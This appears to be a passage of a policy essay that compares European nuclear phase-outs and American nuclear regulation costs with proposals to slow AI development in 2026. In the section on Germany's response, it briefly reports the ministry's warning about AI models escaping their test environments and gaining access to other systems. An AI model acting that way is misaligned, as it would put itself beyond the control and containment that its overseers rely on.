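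Governments could address this problem in some ways. Grace suggests restricting the supply of computing power through rules on production and trade, which would give inspectors physical goods to count. Inspectors could also work inside the companies. Both would take more intrusive and more international supervision than any of the phase-outs did. In Germany, for example, authorities could enforce the nuclear exit with licences they already controlled.

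The phase-outs were also reversible, as the recent laws in Sweden and Italy show, because engineers elsewhere kept building reactors and the knowledge survived. This is more discouraging for someone who wants to prevent advanced AI forever than for someone who wants time to make it safe. Grace complains that people treat a temporary delay as no delay at all, and Italy's decades without nuclear power show how long a reversible decision can last.

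A pause in AI development would probably be easier to reverse than a nuclear phase-out. Reactors take so long to replace that a phase-out remains in effect for years after its supporters have lost power. An AI company that has paused can start training again as soon as it has permission, with the same staff and computers. A pause would therefore need continuing political support, whereas the German phase-out could last without it once the reactors had closed.

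The timing also differs. Germans gave up nuclear power after decades of living with it, while people who fear a catastrophe from AI want developers to stop before they build the dangerous system. Nuclear power does have precedents for stopping early, since Germany never ran its completed reactor at Kalkar and Austria never opened its finished plant. But the public already knew from other countries what a reactor was and what could go wrong with one.

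Maas is frank about the conditions that AI lacks. He names three that seem to have helped states give up technologies on their own:

- a long path of development with an uncertain payoff and no profitable uses along the way;
- a single institution with firm control of the technology;
- public aversion.

Maas finds these three conditions absent or weaker in AI, and adds that AI lacks many of the features that made coordinated weapons bans possible. The first two conditions were also largely missing from German nuclear power, since the reactors were making money and belonged to several companies. That is mildly encouraging for advocates of an AI slowdown, because it suggests that strong public aversion, the third condition, can sometimes be enough within one country. Aversion is also the condition most likely to have changed since Maas wrote in August 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.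 The first condition has become even less favourable, as companies sell each generation of models while they work on the next.

### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly and to strengthen safety. Two of the company's employees had warned that AI threatened humanity, according to B.T.'s *Tyskland tror ikke på begrænsning af kunstig intelligens* (2026). 凤凰网's *德国数字部：停止AI发展对欧洲不可行 有效监管需中美参与* (2026) reports that Amodei also proposed stationing independent evaluators inside AI companies. This would address part of the problem of checking whether companies comply.

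A spokesperson for Germany's digital ministry replied on 14 September that halting AI development was not a viable option for Europe, which needed more of it to strengthen its digital sovereignty (its ability to manage without foreign technology). But according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Almanya yapay zeka denetimine ABD ve Çin'in katılmasını istedi*, the ministry took the developers' warnings seriously and said that AI models able to escape their test environments and gain access to other systems would be an entirely new kind of threat. It added that effective international oversight would need the United States and China, and that Germany would raise the matter at the G7.

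Amodei had asked for a slower pace and the ministry rejected a halt, so the two statements do not strictly contradict each other. The German press took the answer more broadly. *Bundesregierung gegen Drosselung der KI-Entwicklung in Europa* (2026) describes the government as sceptical of the American companies' proposal to throttle research and development. Later statements by German officials fit that reading. A day later, Thomas Jarzombek, a state secretary for digital affairs, warned that Europe was concentrating too much on regulation and falling behind the United States and China, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Staatssekretär* (2026). At the government's digital summit in November, Wildberger assigned people who stress the risks of AI to "Team Nein" and invited everyone to join his "Team Ja", according to Menhard's *Ein Digitalminister auf Mission* (2026).

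Germany has the strongest record of giving up nuclear power, but it has shown no wish to give up AI. This is evidence against the idea that a phase-out shows a country is generally willing to turn down risky technologies. It is weaker evidence about whether an AI slowdown could happen, since Germany is not home to the leading developers and could not bring one about by itself. The ministry's position leaves room for a joint agreement if the United States and China take part, whereas Germany did not make its nuclear exit conditional on other countries joining.

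## Are the phase-outs a warning against regulating or slowing AI?

The history of nuclear power is also a warning. Opponents of nuclear power sincerely believed they were protecting people, and few had doubts. They held the technology back, so power companies burned more coal and gas, and pollution from those fuels killed more people than nuclear accidents would have. People who fear AI are just as sincere, the argument goes, and could do just as much harm by slowing it down.

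### Who gives the warning

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI on ways to identify AI-written text, wrote in *Should GPT exist?* (2023) that he constantly thinks about the example of nuclear power. He calls the certainty of the activists of the 1970s and 1980s "as misplaced as it's possible to be". In his account, they tied up nuclear power in bureaucracy and kept driving up its cost, which forced the world to rely more on fossil fuels and helped to cause climate change.

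Aaronson then qualifies this by adding that if warming from fossil fuels turned out to be the only thing preventing an ice age, the activists would have saved civilization after all. He uses this far-fetched example to explain why he won't endorse anyone's detailed forecast about AI, whether of utopia or extinction. That conclusion is more modest than "regulating AI will kill people", and it should trouble confident optimists too. A reader commented under the post that many activists of the time expected fossil fuels to run out soon anyway, so they could hardly have foreseen the consequences.

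Later versions are less cautious. Reason's *The Coming Techlash Could Kill AI Innovation Before It Helps Anyone* (2025) predicts that anger over lost jobs and data centres' electricity use could do to AI what the antinuclear movement did to nuclear power in America. It mostly recommends that developers and governments win people over with visible benefits and independent audits. The Washington Examiner's *Leave your AI panic next to yesterday's nuclear power opposition* (2026) attacks proposals in Congress for a moratorium on new data centres. It quotes a newsletter's claim that regulation raised the cost of atomic energy ninefold, and adds that America "ceded nuclear energy dominance to China".

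Andrew Ng (2026), a computer scientist who teaches AI to a large online audience, blames oil companies for spreading fear of nuclear energy. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, published in the 27 March issue of his newsletter, The Batch, he argues that exaggerated safety concerns stifled nuclear development and led to "millions of premature deaths" from air pollution. Aaronson describes well-meaning activists, but Ng suspects that some of today's critics of AI are acting out of self-interest, including big AI companies that want to block free competing models. He uses the nuclear example to support a White House proposal to override state laws that limit AI development.

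None of these writers cites a European phase-out. Reason and the Washington Examiner refer explicitly to the United States. Aaronson and Ng name no country, but both describe obstacles to building nuclear plants, which fits the American experience much better than the German one.

### Closing plants and pricing them out

Unlike Germany and Italy, the United States never decided to close its working reactors. Nuclear plants still supply about a fifth of American electricity, so Reason exaggerates when it describes the industry as effectively destroyed. New construction, however, nearly stopped. According to AI Impacts, reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost 9 times as much, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, kept adding stricter rules.

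Ng's "millions" of deaths can't come from the phase-outs. At the 1,100 deaths a year that AI Impacts cites for Germany, it would take about 900 years to reach one million. Ng gives no source, but Lang (2017), in *Forgone benefits of disruption to nuclear power since late-1960's*, estimates that nuclear power could have prevented up to 10 million deaths between 1980 and 2015. Lang assumes that the falling costs and accelerating construction of the industry's early years would have continued until 2015, making nuclear power about 90% cheaper than it is. That is a lot to extrapolate from a period that ended in 1967, when builders worldwide had started only 32 gigawatts of capacity.

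AI Impacts considers a more modest counterfactual, in which nuclear plants replace coal for another 20% of US electricity. This would prevent about 20,000 deaths a year and save $16 billion in direct costs. Replacing natural gas instead would prevent about 2,000 deaths and save almost nothing in direct costs. Even if nuclear replaced coal, preventing a million deaths would take fifty years. So forgoing nuclear power could have caused millions of deaths worldwide, but only if many countries would otherwise have built far more reactors.

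A government that orders a pause in AI development makes a public decision, as Germany did on nuclear power in 2011, and voters know whom to blame. In the United States, costs rose without anyone deciding to stop building reactors. AI Impacts is unsure whether activists intended the rising costs or the NRC simply had no incentive to care whether anyone built new plants. The American case is therefore a better warning about rules that accumulate over the years than about an announced slowdown.

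### How much of the cost was due to regulation?

The ninefold figure is based on data from *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016). The data are overnight costs, meaning what a plant would cost if it were built overnight, with no interest. *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2016) objects to leaving out interest and accuses the original paper of cherry-picking data. But including interest would probably make the American increase larger, because slower projects accrue more of it.

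Construction costs began rising well before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, they rose by 190% among the 48 American reactors begun from 1967 onwards and finished before the accident.

IFP's *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), a research review by another think tank, explains how rules could have this effect. The number of official guides to acceptable reactor design grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, and new requirements often applied to plants already under construction. Crews tore out finished work, and engineers redesigned whatever connected to it while other crews waited. Because designs kept changing, owners couldn't fix a price in advance. They agreed instead to cover their contractors' costs, which gave the contractors little reason to economise.

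The effect of regulation is harder to quantify. IFP cites a 1980 study that attributed a 176% increase in plant costs between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s to regulation, which multiplies costs by about 2.8. Other causes and later rules would have to multiply costs by a further 3.3 or so to produce a ninefold increase.

The main source for the following decade is Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*. They found that indirect costs, such as engineering and supervision, made up 72% of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987, even though the reactor design they examined had not changed. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (2026) links most of the rise in that period to "accountability type requirements". That category combines regulators' reviews with ordinary project control and testing,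 so the finding is weaker evidence against the regulators than it may appear.

IFP also attributes at least 30% of the cost increase between 1976 and 1988 to regulation, but it misapplies its source. Eash-Gates and colleagues calculated the 30% for the containment building alone, between 1976 and 2017. Their analysis covered only 3–4% of a plant's total cost in 1976 and 1987. The figure also counts only safety work that interfered with construction on site. About 30% more came from research and redesign, some of it for safety reasons, so regulation's share of that building's cost increase could be higher.

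Poor management also contributed to the cost increase. Nuclear construction workers in a 1980 study cited by IFP lost about 11 hours a week waiting for materials and tools, and nearly 6 hours redoing work. Changing rules explain the repeated work better than they explain the missing tools. Pielke (2026), in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, argues that the cost increase must have been a policy choice because some other countries avoided it. But those countries differed in more than their safety rules. Pielke also notes that four American manufacturers sold dozens of distinct designs, which made it hard to learn from repetition.

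Unstable rules seem to have done more damage to nuclear power than strict ones. France built 58 reactors between 1970 and 2000 at much lower cost than the American ones. The head of its state power company recalled that the company saved engineers' clever ideas for the next series of reactors and changed nothing in the current one. Critics of American regulation often blame the principle that radiation exposure should be "as low as reasonably achievable", but IFP points out that every country and the US Navy have adopted it.

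Regulation was a major cause of the increase and may well have been the largest. The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* is right to criticise people who deny that it had any significant effect. But rules that raise costs are overregulation only if they cost more than the harm they prevent, and some of these rules filled dangerous gaps. Engineers did not design nuclear plants for earthquakes until a company proposed one near California's San Andreas fault. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that a 1% longer wait for an operating licence was associated with 0.4% fewer reports of minor safety incidents per month. This is only a correlation, and it concerns minor incidents rather than meltdowns, but it suggests that the delays may have made plants somewhat safer.

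Better evidence may come from the United States, where the Trump administration is trying to speed up the approval and construction of reactors. The Energy Innovation Reform Project's *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (2026) recommends ending mandatory hearings and reassessing the "as low as reasonably achievable" standard. If costs stay high after such reforms, regulation will look like a less important cause, though the industry's loss of much of its skilled workforce and many of its suppliers could also keep costs high.

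### The exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum

Ulrik Horn, who comes from the energy industry, objected to the claim that overregulation made nuclear power too expensive. He wrote on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, after hearing prominent members make the claim on podcasts. He thought they were overconfident. One reader replied that the article Horn had linked to supported the claim, because nuclear power used to be cheaper and its cost still varies greatly between countries, which suggests that lighter rules would reduce it.

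Horn answered that he could find no good estimate of how much regulation mattered, but he wouldn't accept coal as the safety standard. Wind and solar power cause about as few deaths per unit of electricity as nuclear power, and he thought it would be reckless to let more wind-farm workers die to save money. His argument is reasonable for new plants today but less persuasive for the 1970s, when the realistic alternative to a reactor was usually coal.

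Johannes Ackva, who has researched nuclear power for the same movement, took a position between the two. He believes that overregulation raised costs significantly and that activists pursued it deliberately. He also blames flat demand for electricity, America's many separate utilities and the deregulation of power markets. He expects the evidence always to allow several explanations, because there are many possible causes and only about thirty countries to compare. Ackva's view fits the construction research best, although that research contains little evidence of what activists intended.

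Even if regulation caused most of the American increase, a rule that changes halfway through a project wastes much less work for an AI company than for a reactor builder. Most American reactors took 10 to 15 years to build and earned nothing until they were finished. An AI company can train a model in months while it sells the previous one.

### A bet of everything

Scott Alexander, a blogger who often writes about AI risk, replied to Aaronson in *Kelly Bets on Civilization* (2023). He accepts that opposition to nuclear power did great harm and that technology has generally been a very good bet. But a society can reverse a decision to give up nuclear power, as Sweden has, while extinction is irreversible. Deaths from air pollution are also permanent, so the loss is recoverable only for society as a whole.

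The title refers to the Kelly criterion, a rule for how much of your money to stake if you want it to grow as fast as possible over many bets. When a bet either doubles the stake or loses it, the right share is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. With a 75% chance of winning, you should stake half of what you have each time. After ten such bets, the two strategies compare as follows:

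| | Stake everything each time | Stake half each time |
|---|---|---|
| Average final wealth | 58 times the start | 9.3 times the start |
| Median final wealth | Nothing | 6.4 times the start |
| Chance of losing everything | 94.4% | 0% |
| Chance of ending with less than the start | 94.4% | 22% |

Staking everything has a much higher average payoff, but all of it comes from the 5.6% chance of winning ten times in a row and ending up with 1,024 times the original sum. Alexander argues that developing a technology that could destroy the world means staking everything, and that you shouldn't do that even when the odds are good.

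The Kelly criterion can't settle how much risk a society should accept. Someone who valued every extra dollar equally would be right to stake everything. AI development consists of many steps, most of which put very little at stake. Under the rule, developers can take those steps, and should even take larger ones as long as the results are good. The rule is an argument against the step that could be fatal, and developers may not know in advance which step that is. This is a stronger reason to move slowly enough to learn from each model than to give up AI altogether.

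Most of the disagreement is about how likely an AI catastrophe is. An activist in 1975 who believed nuclear power could end civilization could have used Alexander's argument unchanged, and would have been wrong about the risk. Aaronson writes that he might accept a 2% chance of existential catastrophe in return for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. One of his readers replied that nobody could reasonably put the chance from AI below 30%. If the chance is one in a million, and AI could help prevent pandemics or wars, slowing down could be the greater danger. The world has seen severe reactor accidents, and they were regional disasters, but nobody has comparable evidence about the worst that advanced AI could do.

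Delay also causes deaths. *My techno-optimism* argues that delaying technology by even a decade does enormous harm, because the past century's gains in life expectancy far outweigh the losses from its wars and famines. For a rough calculation, suppose that advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of the approximately 60 million deaths that occur each year. Each year of delay would then cause 6 million deaths. With 8 billion people alive, a year's delay would still prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,300.

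That is a low threshold for anyone who takes extinction seriously, and counting future generations would lower it further. But the delay has to reduce the danger, and it might not, even if the risk of catastrophe is high. If developers learned nothing about safety during a year's delay, or a less careful rival caught up, the delay could lead to millions of deaths without reducing the danger.

### Rules that protect an industry

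On a third reading, the history supports early safety rules because they protect the technology's own prospects. An article in Just Security (2025), an online journal of law and security policy, argues that accidents ruined nuclear power's prospects by turning the public against it, and that AI could have its own "Chernobyl moment". More than half of Americans supported expanding nuclear power in the early 1970s, but nearly two-thirds opposed it by 1984. The article cites a statistical analysis that associates Three Mile Island with a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide. It also mentions Germany's phase-out, but gives the mistaken impression that all 17 reactors closed at once.

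Just Security recommends light oversight: government experts who test the most advanced models, a central system for reporting AI incidents, and plans for responding to a crisis. The construction research somewhat supports acting early, since the most expensive nuclear rules were those introduced when plants were half built.

But the article puts too much weight on accidents. American costs had nearly tripled before Three Mile Island, and no reactor begun between 1978 and 2013 has entered service in the United States. The accident also happened after years of rapidly growing regulation, so it is far from certain that light oversight would prevent an AI disaster. And an industry can suffer for an accident that its own regulators could not have prevented. Italy's reactors closed after an explosion in the Soviet Union, and American oversight would do little to stop a careless AI developer in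 another country from causing a similar backlash.
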